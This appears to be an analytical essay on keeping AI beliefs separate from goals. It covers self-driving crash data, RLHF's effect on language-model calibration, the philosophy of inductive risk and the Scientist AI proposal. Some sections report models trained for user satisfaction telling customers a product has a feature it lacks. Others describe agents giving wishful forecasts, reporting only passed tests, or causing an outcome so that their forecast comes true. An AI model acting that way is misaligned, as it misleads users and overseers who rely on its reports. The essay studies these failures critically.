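Each company's technical case also helps its business. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports Waymo's view that purely end-to-end systems can't meet its safety standard, but notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start. Elluswamy advises buying a Tesla in his 2026 talk. Understanding AI says Tesla and the British company Wayve probably understate how modular their systems are because investors like the idea of a radically new approach.

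### The crash records

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the regulator, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, counting doubtful cases as crashes that a person would have reported. Of the 736 crashes on public roads reported across several companies, 159 met this standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars.

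Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix, where human drivers crash more often than in San Francisco, so the mix of cities could have affected the result. The table includes a check for this, which applies each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles there.

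| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the local human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 50.0 | 64 | 192 |

With this adjustment, Waymo's rate is still 67% lower. Other differences are harder to adjust for. The San Francisco figures for human drivers include Oakland and other places where Waymo didn't operate. The study left out freeways for both groups, but Waymo still seems to have driven on slower streets. Nearly half of its crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

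Waymo cars had injury crashes 81% less often than human drivers, partly because about half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one in 50 million miles, so this is weak evidence about the risk of death. Waymo's own figures, reported in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), show a similar reduction in injury crashes over 271 million miles.

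Nobody can calculate a comparable official rate for Tesla, because companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board, and Tesla reported 14 crashes to the regulator in the first eight months (Bloomberg, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). The news site Electrek estimates that this is one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate (cited in Grzelewski, *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, 2026).

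The comparison with human drivers is doubtful, since drivers report fewer of their minor crashes. Waymo's reports are a closer comparison. Its driverless cars had 372 crashes of any size in the IIHS study, or one every 134,000 miles, although the reporting rules then covered more trivial contacts than they did for Tesla. Electrek based Tesla's rate on about 800,000 paid miles, so including any miles without a paying passenger would improve it. With only 14 crashes, Tesla's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000.

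Later filings don't settle the matter, because we can't calculate an incident rate without the mileage. In *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, Alvarez (2026) found two incidents from mid-June to mid-July 2026. In both, a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla.

Far more Teslas use Full Self-Driving (FSD) with a human driver supervising. Elluswamy says it has been twice as safe over 10 billion miles as manual driving with active safety features, and other Tesla leaders have claimed it is ten times as safe as a human driver. Two US senators criticise Tesla's statistics in a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), which draws on a Reuters investigation. Tesla compared crashes in which its airbags deployed with national figures for crashes that required towing, a broader category that includes milder crashes. It also compared its fairly new cars with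 an older national fleet. Finally, it counted a crash as involving FSD only if the system was active within the five seconds before the crash, whereas the regulator uses 30 seconds, so Tesla's figures may omit crashes in which a driver took over too late.

Comparing FSD with manual driving in similar cars would remove the difference in the cars' ages, but it would measure the driver and the system together, because drivers choose when to switch FSD on and can correct its mistakes. Federal records add little detail because Tesla redacts its crash descriptions. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that these redactions limit what the public can learn about the deaths.

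### Why crash rates can't isolate the training method

Even with perfect crash data, comparing Waymo with Tesla wouldn't test end-to-end training, because both companies use it. They also differ in many ways. Waymo has lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Waymo's separate layer can block a bad path regardless of how the system that produced it was trained. The companies have operated in different places, and Tesla's early robotaxis had monitors who could step in.

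Waymo's good record doesn't show that the design it published in December 2025 is safer than a belief-first one either. The IIHS data end in 2024, and Waymo has been replacing many specialised models with fewer, larger ones over the years, so the cars in the study may have run software that differed from the published design.

A fair test would use the same cars, sensors, maps and streets, and change only whether planning errors could train perception. Wang and colleagues did this on recorded drives with ForeDrive, but crashes are too rare for a quick test on the road. If one version had 20% fewer crashes than the other, each would have to drive about 275 million miles, at Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is slightly more than Waymo's whole fleet had driven by September 2026. A company could learn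 more from fewer miles by also counting near misses and checking the perception outputs against what was on the road.

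## Language models: what preference training does to stated and acted-on beliefs

Language models are easier to study than cars in one respect, because the same network goes through both kinds of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, with no reward for pleasing anyone. Engineers then adjust it to give answers people prefer. Researchers can therefore compare the model before and after its loss includes value judgments.

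### Pretraining as forecasting

During pretraining, a model reads part of a passage and gives every possible next word a probability, and log loss scores it on the word that actually follows. Because log loss is strictly proper even with many possible outcomes, the best probability for each word is the share of similar passages in which it comes next, which makes pretraining belief-first.

But these forecasts are about which text comes next, whether or not it is true. If 80% of the passages that begin "Lightning never strikes" continue with "twice", the best probability for "twice" is 80%, although lightning often strikes the same place twice.

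Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simple reason to expect pretrained models to be calibrated in this sense. Take all the passages to which a model gives more than some fixed probability, and suppose their probabilities add up to 40% but they make up 50% of the training text. Raising all their probabilities by the same small factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would reduce the log loss. Training can keep making this easy improvement until the two totals match.

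A calibrated model can still produce falsehoods, even if every sentence it learned from was true, when it turns a reasonable belief into a definite statement. For example, a model that has learned nothing about a person's birthday may sensibly give 365 dates equal probability. But it answers by sampling from those probabilities, so it names one date and is wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues prove a result that implies, roughly, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

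### How human feedback tilts the probabilities

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to maximise

average reward − λ × (distance from the pretrained model),

where the distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A small λ lets the model move further in pursuit of reward. Gans shows that, at the optimum, the probability of an answer z is proportional to

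(pretrained probability of z) × exp(r(z)/λ),

where r(z) is its reward. This is called exponential tilting.

Suppose someone asks whether a supplement will cure their insomnia. The pretrained model answers "yes" 30% of the time and "no" 70%. People prefer good news, so the reward model gives "yes" a reward of 1 and "no" a 0.

| λ | Factor applied to the odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
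| Pretrained model | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.96 |

With two answers, tilting multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, just as outcome weighting does. A reward gap of 4.6λ has the same effect as weights of 99 to 1. Anyone who knew the rewards and λ could divide the odds by that factor and recover the original 30%. This is much harder with a real model, because the reward model scores whole passages and training may stop well short of the optimum.

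### When tilting helps and when it hurts

Gans's separation theorem can apply to yes-or-no classifiers that check whether a draft answer is acceptable. Gans proves other results, about tilting, for how the answer itself is written.

If the reward equals the probability that an answer is acceptable, and the objective stays the same, tilting moves probability from worse answers to better ones, so the model becomes more likely to exceed any given standard of quality. In the insomnia example, a reward for accuracy would have pushed the model towards "no".

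Tilting can make a model less able to serve users who want different things. Suppose training rewards only precision. A technical answer scores 0.9 for precision and 0.3 for clarity, while a plain answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. With a small λ, the model nearly always gives the technical answer, so a reader who wants clarity gets an answer that scores 0.3 for it. A system that drew several answers from the pretrained model and chose the clearest could give that reader the plain answer, which scores 0.8. Gans proves that choosing among the pretrained model's answers is better on average than tilting if λ is small enough and users' objectives sometimes favour a different answer.

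This comparison favors choosing afterwards because it assumes a selector that always finds the best answer. Such a selector would do at least as well as the tilted model even on the original objective. In practice, generating many answers takes time and computing power, and Gans accepts that tilting may be better when a system can generate only a few. The theorem also assumes a fixed prompt. But a reader can often ask for a plain answer, and engineers can reward a model for following such requests.

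A faulty reward can make strong tilting harmful. In Gans's example, a pretrained model gives three answers probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward partly depends on an irrelevant feature that the rare answer has a lot of, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and the answer least likely to be acceptable gets the highest. Gans calculates the average acceptability before tilting and in the limit as λ approaches zero. The table adds the values in between.

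| λ | Average chance that the answer is acceptable |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.400 |

Moderate tilting improves the answers because it mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first. Strong enough tilting favours the third answer, which is the worst of the three but has the highest reward. An engineer who tested only moderate tilting would see nothing wrong with the reward.

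### Calibration before and after

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains the best-known early evidence that this later training affects calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for A, B, C and D closely matched how often those answers were correct, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures, but its training rewarded correct answers rather than answers people liked. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and asked it to state its confidence in each answer. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

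On the kind of question used in training, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The model's average squared error was also 0.37, which is what a model would get by always claiming 100% confidence and being right 63% of the time, so the lower calibration error doesn't mean that the model became better at judging its own answers. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed, and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which is again about what constant claims of certainty would produce.

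These results can't be compared directly with GPT-4's, because OpenAI looked at the probabilities from which GPT-4 drew its answers, while Damani and colleagues looked at the confidence their model stated in writing. The two can differ within one model. After the training on correctness, the written confidence had an AUC of 0.50, so it was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities of the words in the answer were too high on average, but they had an AUC of 0.72, so they still contained information that the written confidence lacked.

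### Belief, speech and action

A language model's "belief" about how likely something is could mean at least three things: any probability represented in its internal activity, the probability it states when asked, or the probability its actions imply. Training could change any of these without changing the others.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether RLHF changes what a model believes or only what it says. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. The study compared small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants in 3,600 scenarios. A customer wanted a certain feature, and the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had it, showed that the product lacked it, or left the question open. The table shows how often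 Llama-3-8b told the customer that the product had the feature.

| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 6 times |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% | 21 times |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 16 times |

The odds of a "yes" rose in all three cases, as they would if training had biased the model towards good news regardless of the evidence. More than 80% of the trained assistants' responses received the top satisfaction rating. However, the harm from literally true but misleading statements nearly doubled, as measured by how well customers' purchases suited them.

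To measure belief, Liang and colleagues asked the model a separate multiple-choice question about the product and recorded the probability of the first word of its answer. They then calculated the correlation between this measure and the model's claims to customers. Their index of indifference to truth, which is 1 minus the absolute value of that correlation, rose by 0.285 after RLHF. They conclude that the model's commitment to reporting the truth had weakened more than its understanding of what was true.

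The index alone can't support this conclusion, because it would also rise if training had scrambled the beliefs. Liang and colleagues also found that positive claims increased most where measured belief was low, which fits their explanation better. But the probability of a first word is still part of the model's output, and the GPT-4 result shows that reinforcement learning can change such probabilities too. A stronger test would examine the network's internal activity before and after training.

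Damani and colleagues examined internal activity, but only after training. They fitted a linear probe to the final layer of their correctness-trained model to predict whether each answer was right. Its AUC was only 0.55, so the probe found little that the model had not stated. They also trained a full-sized language model to make the same prediction from the question and the written solution, and it reached 0.66. The probe's weak result may therefore reflect the limits of a linear probe.

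Preference training doesn't always remove the link between a model's confidence and its actions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studied when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, declined to answer questions. The researchers estimated its confidence from its output probabilities and corrected the estimate using 1,000 other questions. The corrected estimate predicted when the model would decline better than the other predictors they compared. GPT-4o declined about half the time when its confidence was 77%, as if a wrong answer were a little over three times as bad as a right one was good.

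### Do decisions fit stated probabilities?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on the probabilities they state. The researchers used GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For each of 200 cases per task, they asked the model for the probability of illness in one conversation and, in another, whether it would diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They repeated this five times.

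Because choices alone don't determine beliefs, Yamin and colleagues looked for conditions that must hold however heavily the model weighs each kind of mistake. One is that the stated probability should capture everything the model uses to predict the illness. If two patients receive the same stated probability but the model diagnoses only one of them, that patient should be no more likely to be ill than the other. The other condition is that, as the stated probability rises, decisions should shift towards those that make more sense for ill patients. Yamin and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can be stricter unless the tester knows how the model weighs mistakes or looks inside it.

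All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers predicted illness from the stated probability, then added the model's decision as a predictor and checked how much the squared error fell. On average, it fell by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The decisions thus contained information that the stated probabilities lacked, though not much for the stronger models. The models did better on the second condition. Their decisions clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly in the wrong direction in only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever.

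The kind of distortion that outcome weighting causes can't explain the failures. A model that always said 75% when it believed 3%, and distorted other probabilities just as consistently, would pass both tests, because each stated number would still correspond to one belief. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the failures either. Random variation is a more likely cause. If a model's answers vary around a steadier estimate that also guides its decisions, the decisions will provide information that the answers don't, even though the model is hiding nothing. The study also can't show whether preference training is responsible, because it didn't test the models before that training.

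### Inferring what a model values

In May 2026, the same group went a step further in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Using the same models and tasks, they took the stated probabilities as beliefs and looked for the costs that best explained the decisions. In their statistical model, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to

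exp(−expected loss of the action).

Fitting this to the decisions gives the relative penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. The researchers also asked each model what penalties it would use. The table shows how often a model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and each set of penalties. For the last column, the researchers included the model's earlier stated probability in the question and inferred the penalties again.

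| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from decisions | Costs inferred when the question included the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |

The models described their own priorities poorly. The comparison is biased towards the inferred costs, because the researchers chose them to fit these decisions. Some of the agreement between those costs and the decisions is also uninformative, because in some settings the models deferred almost every time, which a low cost of deferral easily explains.

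Giving a model a probability also changed the values implied by its decisions. It deferred less, as if deferral had become a worse outcome. When the researchers supplied the true probabilities, they couldn't predict the benefit by assuming that only the model's beliefs had changed. The correlation between predicted and actual benefit was −0.26, but it was 0.75 when they also allowed for the change in implied values. So correcting only a model's beliefs may also shift its apparent values.

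### Changing only the stakes

In the May study, Yamin and colleagues also directly tested whether stakes affect stated beliefs. They asked again for the probability of illness, this time stating how bad a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral would each be. That information has no bearing on whether the patient is ill. The table compares the typical change in the answer with the variation when they repeated the original question.

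| Model | Variation when repeating the question | Change when the question listed costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 |

With high reasoning, GPT-5's answers changed barely more than they did when the same prompt was repeated. DeepSeek-R1's and Llama 4 Scout's changed considerably more, though any rewording might have some effect. In the February study, the group had instead told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error. This changed Llama 4 Scout's answers substantially, but DeepSeek-R1's no more than repetition did. So Llama 4 Scout seems sensitive to wording in general, while DeepSeek-R1 may be responding to the costs themselves.

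These figures measure only the size of the change, not whether a model raises its probability of illness when a missed case becomes more harmful, as outcome weighting would make it do. For every model except Llama 4 Scout, the probabilities stated alongside the stakes also fell further short of the first condition in the February study. Users who want to know what such a model believes should therefore ask for the probability before mentioning the stakes.

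### Rewarding honest confidence

Engineers can restore a proper scoring rule during reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues asked their model for an answer and a confidence q, and gave it the reward

correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The squared term is the Brier score, so the best report is q = p, and the average reward is then

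p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected reward rises with p, the probability that the answer is right, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. Giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of zero earns a reward of 0.

Log loss would not work here, although it is also proper. An honest report on an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The deliberately wrong answer would also do better than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues avoid this with a scoring rule whose penalty has a limit.

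The new reward cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on the kind of question used in training, while accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%. On the six other sets of questions, calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still substantial. The separate language model that Damani and colleagues trained to judge answers did almost as well, with errors of 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on the others. Engineers can thus get much of the benefit without changing how the first model learns, if they have the computing power to run two. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier score from the reward for correctness, and draws on confidence expressed during the model's reasoning. Both methods need questions with checkable answers, so they can't directly calibrate confidence where engineers have only people's preferences to train on.

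### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how developers test models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a wild guess scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

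p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. Stating the penalty lets one model serve people with different priorities.

Training a model to do this proved difficult. In an earlier attempt, Wu and colleagues stated a threshold in each question and applied the matching penalty, but the model made errors at about the same rate whatever the threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace the failure mainly to a step in a common training algorithm. The algorithm draws several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the results by the rewards' standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and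 this step leaves them unchanged. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9. Their average is −4 and their standard deviation is 5, so they also become 1 and −1, and the model can't learn from the difference in penalty.

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds so that the largest penalties wouldn't make training unstable. The division may also explain part of the overconfidence that follows training on correctness, since they cite Bereket and Leskovec's finding that models trained without it are less overconfident.

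With these changes, a four-billion-parameter model did respond to the threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%. Its average accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% requested at the highest threshold. It did worst on a test of obscure facts, where its accuracy fell short of the threshold by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for a model trained only for correctness.

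A decision to answer shows only that the model is acting as if its confidence is above the threshold. A user could narrow the range by repeating a question with many thresholds, much as adding decisions with different thresholds narrows the probability bands of a model trained on decision loss. He and colleagues raised the threshold in steps of 0.01 on competition mathematics problems, and a larger model declined more and more of them. They don't assume that one underlying confidence explains all these decisions. Researchers could test that idea by checking whether the model answers each problem at every threshold below some level and declines it at every threshold above that level.

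## Whether an honest general agent may let stakes affect its beliefs

A language model seems to make an error if it changes its stated probability of illness because the question lists the harm a mistake could cause. Yet people often demand more evidence when more is at stake, without being thought dishonest. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether this caution should affect scientists' conclusions or only how other people use them.

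### Accepting a hypothesis

Rudner (1953) points out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. So if accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, judging how much mistakes matter is also part of it.

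Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agrees that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, but concludes from this that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and let other people decide how to act.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that a physician might give to children and a vet might give to pet monkeys. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the batch contains active virus. The physician, who will accept a risk of at most 0.01%, should reject the batch. The vet, who will accept a risk of up to 1%, should use it. A scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe will therefore give one of them the wrong advice. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist instead reports the 0.1% chance, both can decide correctly. Gans makes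 much the same argument for belief-first training when users differ.

Jeffrey also criticises minimax, a rule that lets losses take the place of beliefs. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it for cases in which nobody can justify a starting probability. The rule is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. Wald showed that this usually amounts to acting on the least favourable probabilities, as if a hostile Nature had picked them. If a hospital has no X-rays and its doctors consider a missed pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the least favourable share of ill patients is 1%, the share at which even the best policy has the largest expected loss. If the doctors decided that the two mistakes were equally bad, the least favourable share would jump to 50%, although nothing about the disease had changed. Jeffrey objects that minimax, like the opposite rule of assuming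 the best, treats Nature as sensitive to human likes and dislikes. He accepts that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but has no account of when it is.

### Whether a probability is itself an acceptance

Rudner had already answered the suggestion that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and has therefore judged the evidence for that number to be strong enough. Jeffrey replies that scientists shouldn't accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he counts Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for this view. Another difficulty is that scientists don't usually report probabilities for their theories. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are.

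Part of Rudner's objection doesn't apply to a trained model. The model can output 0.03 without first deciding that 0.03 is well enough supported, and under a strictly proper loss the true probability has the lowest expected loss, however harmful a mistake would be. But engineers still have to choose a network, decide how much data to collect, and judge when the probabilities are good enough to use, and those decisions depend on the stakes.

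Stakes need not bias the result, however. A hospital that treats patients once their risk reaches 1% has reason to collect enough data to tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, while a hospital that treats at 50% does not. The extra data could move an estimate up or down. Rudner's reply therefore gives a good reason to let stakes determine how carefully someone estimates a probability, but not to let them push the estimate in a chosen direction.

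### Values in methods, reports and knowledge

Philosophers call the chance of error in drawing a conclusion from incomplete evidence inductive risk. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, challenges the traditional view that values may influence how scientists discover ideas but not how they justify them. In earlier work, from 2000, Douglas found that inductive risk arises well before the final conclusion, when scientists choose methods and describe data.

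The best-known example concerns rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists who examined slides of the rats' livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Suppose 10 slides out of 100 clearly show tumours and another 20 are ambiguous. A pathologist who fears missing a danger might count 30 tumours, while one who fears needless regulation might count 10. Anyone who calculates a probability from either count will unknowingly build the pathologist's values into it.

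This is harder for Jeffrey to answer than the vaccine case, because the scientist who reports the probability relies on data that somebody else has already accepted. The pathologist could give each doubtful slide a 50% chance of showing a tumour, for an expected total of 20, and the analysis could carry that uncertainty forward. But nobody can do this for every small judgment in a study, such as whether an instrument was working properly. Some values will therefore influence the results, and a reader can allow for them only if the researchers disclose how they settled the doubtful cases. Douglas still holds that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough but are not themselves evidence that a claim is true.

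Reporting a result raises a separate problem. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate. Suppose an advisor must describe a flood as "unlikely" if its probability is below 33% and "about as likely as not" if it is higher, and the advisor's estimate is between 30% and 36%. To choose a phrase, the advisor must judge which misunderstanding would be worse. That judgment affects what the advisor asserts, but the advisor's degree of belief can stay the same with either phrase.

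Pragmatic encroachment is the view that stakes can affect whether a person knows something. In its standard example, which the philosopher Keith DeRose introduced in 1992, someone remembers on a Friday that a bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on it, we might say they know that the bank will be open tomorrow. If they will lose their house unless they deposit a cheque tomorrow, it seems that they don't know and should check. Jason Stanley argued in 2005 that the stakes do affect whether the person knows, while others think the stakes change only what people mean by "know".

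The person could be 95% confident in both cases. The stakes change only whether 95% is enough, so most versions of the view leave degrees of belief alone. An agent that also adjusted its degrees of belief would risk counting the stakes twice. Suppose a hospital multiplied each patient's estimated odds of pneumonia by 99 because a missed case is so harmful, then applied the 1% threshold for the same reason. It would treat everyone with more than about a 1 in 9,800 chance of having pneumonia.

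### Choosing questions and choosing answers

Scientists choose what to study partly by what they care about. Rudner didn't rest his argument against value-free science on this, because its defenders could reply that the choice comes before the research. The distinction between choosing a question and choosing its answer helps show which effects of stakes on an AI agent are harmless.

Suppose a hospital can give one patient a perfect scan. For a patient with a 1% chance of pneumonia, the scan would remove an expected loss of 0.99. For a patient with a 40% chance it would remove 0.60, and for one with a 0.1% chance only 0.10. The hospital should scan the patient with the 1% chance, a choice based entirely on costs. As with input weighting, the costs determine which patient the hospital scans but don't affect what it concludes from the scan.

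An agent can be dishonest in how it selects data. When checking a bridge design, it may reasonably spend most of its tests on the joint whose failure would kill the most people. But if it then reports only the tests that the joint passed, it makes the joint look safer than the tests showed. *JANUS* (2026), a study of how goals distort what language models tell people, draws on earlier research into "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression. An agent could mislead itself in the same way if it kept only the passed tests in memory.

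Choosing categories is harder, because every category leaves something out. Tesla's five-second definition of a crash involving its driving system and the regulator's 30-second one measure different things, so each has its own correct figure. A company misleads people if it picks the definition after seeing which gives the better figure, or if readers assume a different definition. Categories also limit what later users can learn, since a car whose model has no category for puddles can't give the probability of one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) accepts that a world model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. But a generalist agent's purpose includes tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

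Another hard case is stopping an inquiry once it gives the answer you want. Suppose a treatment works for half of all patients. A researcher tries it on up to three people, one at a time, and stops as soon as successes outnumber failures. If the researcher repeats this many times, the reported success rates will average about 67%. Many people would conclude that stopping early is always dishonest.

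However, the bias comes from treating the success rate as the estimate. Suppose an agent starts with a 50% probability that a plan is safe, updates it correctly after every test, and stops when it reaches 95%. Reaching 95% takes evidence that is 19 times as probable if the plan is safe as if it is unsafe. An unsafe plan will produce such evidence at most one time in 19, however long the agent keeps testing. If the agent has to reach 99.9%, the limit is one time in 999. Stakes can therefore determine when the agent stops testing, much as Rudner said, provided the agent counts every test and judges correctly how probable each result was.

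An agent can break that condition without hiding anything. If it rechecks its work only after a failed test, it will correct the false failures and keep the false passes. Its final probability will then be too high unless it accounts for the uneven checking.

### The case for keeping a general agent's beliefs separate

A general agent might book a flight, repair some software and summarise a medical study on the same day, for people with different priorities. If its estimates reflect one set of stakes, they will be wrong for the next user or goal. Jeffrey's physician and vet are a small example of this problem.

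People who oversee the agent also need to know what it believes. Suppose an agent reports that deleting some old files is very unlikely to cause harm. If its training mixed probability with importance, the report could mean that harm is improbable or that the agent gives this kind of harm little weight. An overseer would respond differently to each. An accurate probability lets the overseer decide, independently of the agent, how much risk to accept.

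Rewards can also make forecasts wishful. Suppose people tend to approve plans that look likely to succeed, so training rewards an agent for confident forecasts as well as accurate ones. Let f be its forecast of success, and let y be 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the reward is

bf − (f − y)²,

and the plan's true chance of success is p, the best forecast is p + b/2, up to a maximum of 1. With b = 0.4, the agent does best by forecasting 50% for a plan that has a 30% chance. Anyone who knew b could subtract the bias, but human approval doesn't come with a known constant.

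Removing the bonus doesn't solve the whole problem if the agent can affect the outcome. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make sure of it. An agent scored only on squared error has the same incentive. If a plan has a 60% chance of success, an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.24, while forecasting failure and causing it has a loss of zero. Rewarding success as well can remove this incentive, as in the combined reward that Damani and colleagues used for language models.

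Even honest forecasts can become too optimistic when an agent uses them to choose. Suppose it compares ten plans that each have a 50% chance of success, and its forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest forecast will average about 65%. Separate training doesn't prevent this. The agent has to allow for the fact that it has often overestimated the plan that looks best.

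### Scientist AI

The most ambitious proposal for separating beliefs from goals is the "Scientist AI" described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference system would use them to answer questions. People could use it to do scientific research, check the actions that other AI agents propose, and study how to build more capable AI safely. Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it.

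*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. Its proposed design aims for high intelligence while limiting the other two. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this would work. The central part of the design, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data and some starting assumptions. The paper calls the Predictor honest if its answers are calibrated and don't depend on how useful their consequences would be. An honest Predictor can still be wrong when its data or assumptions are poor.

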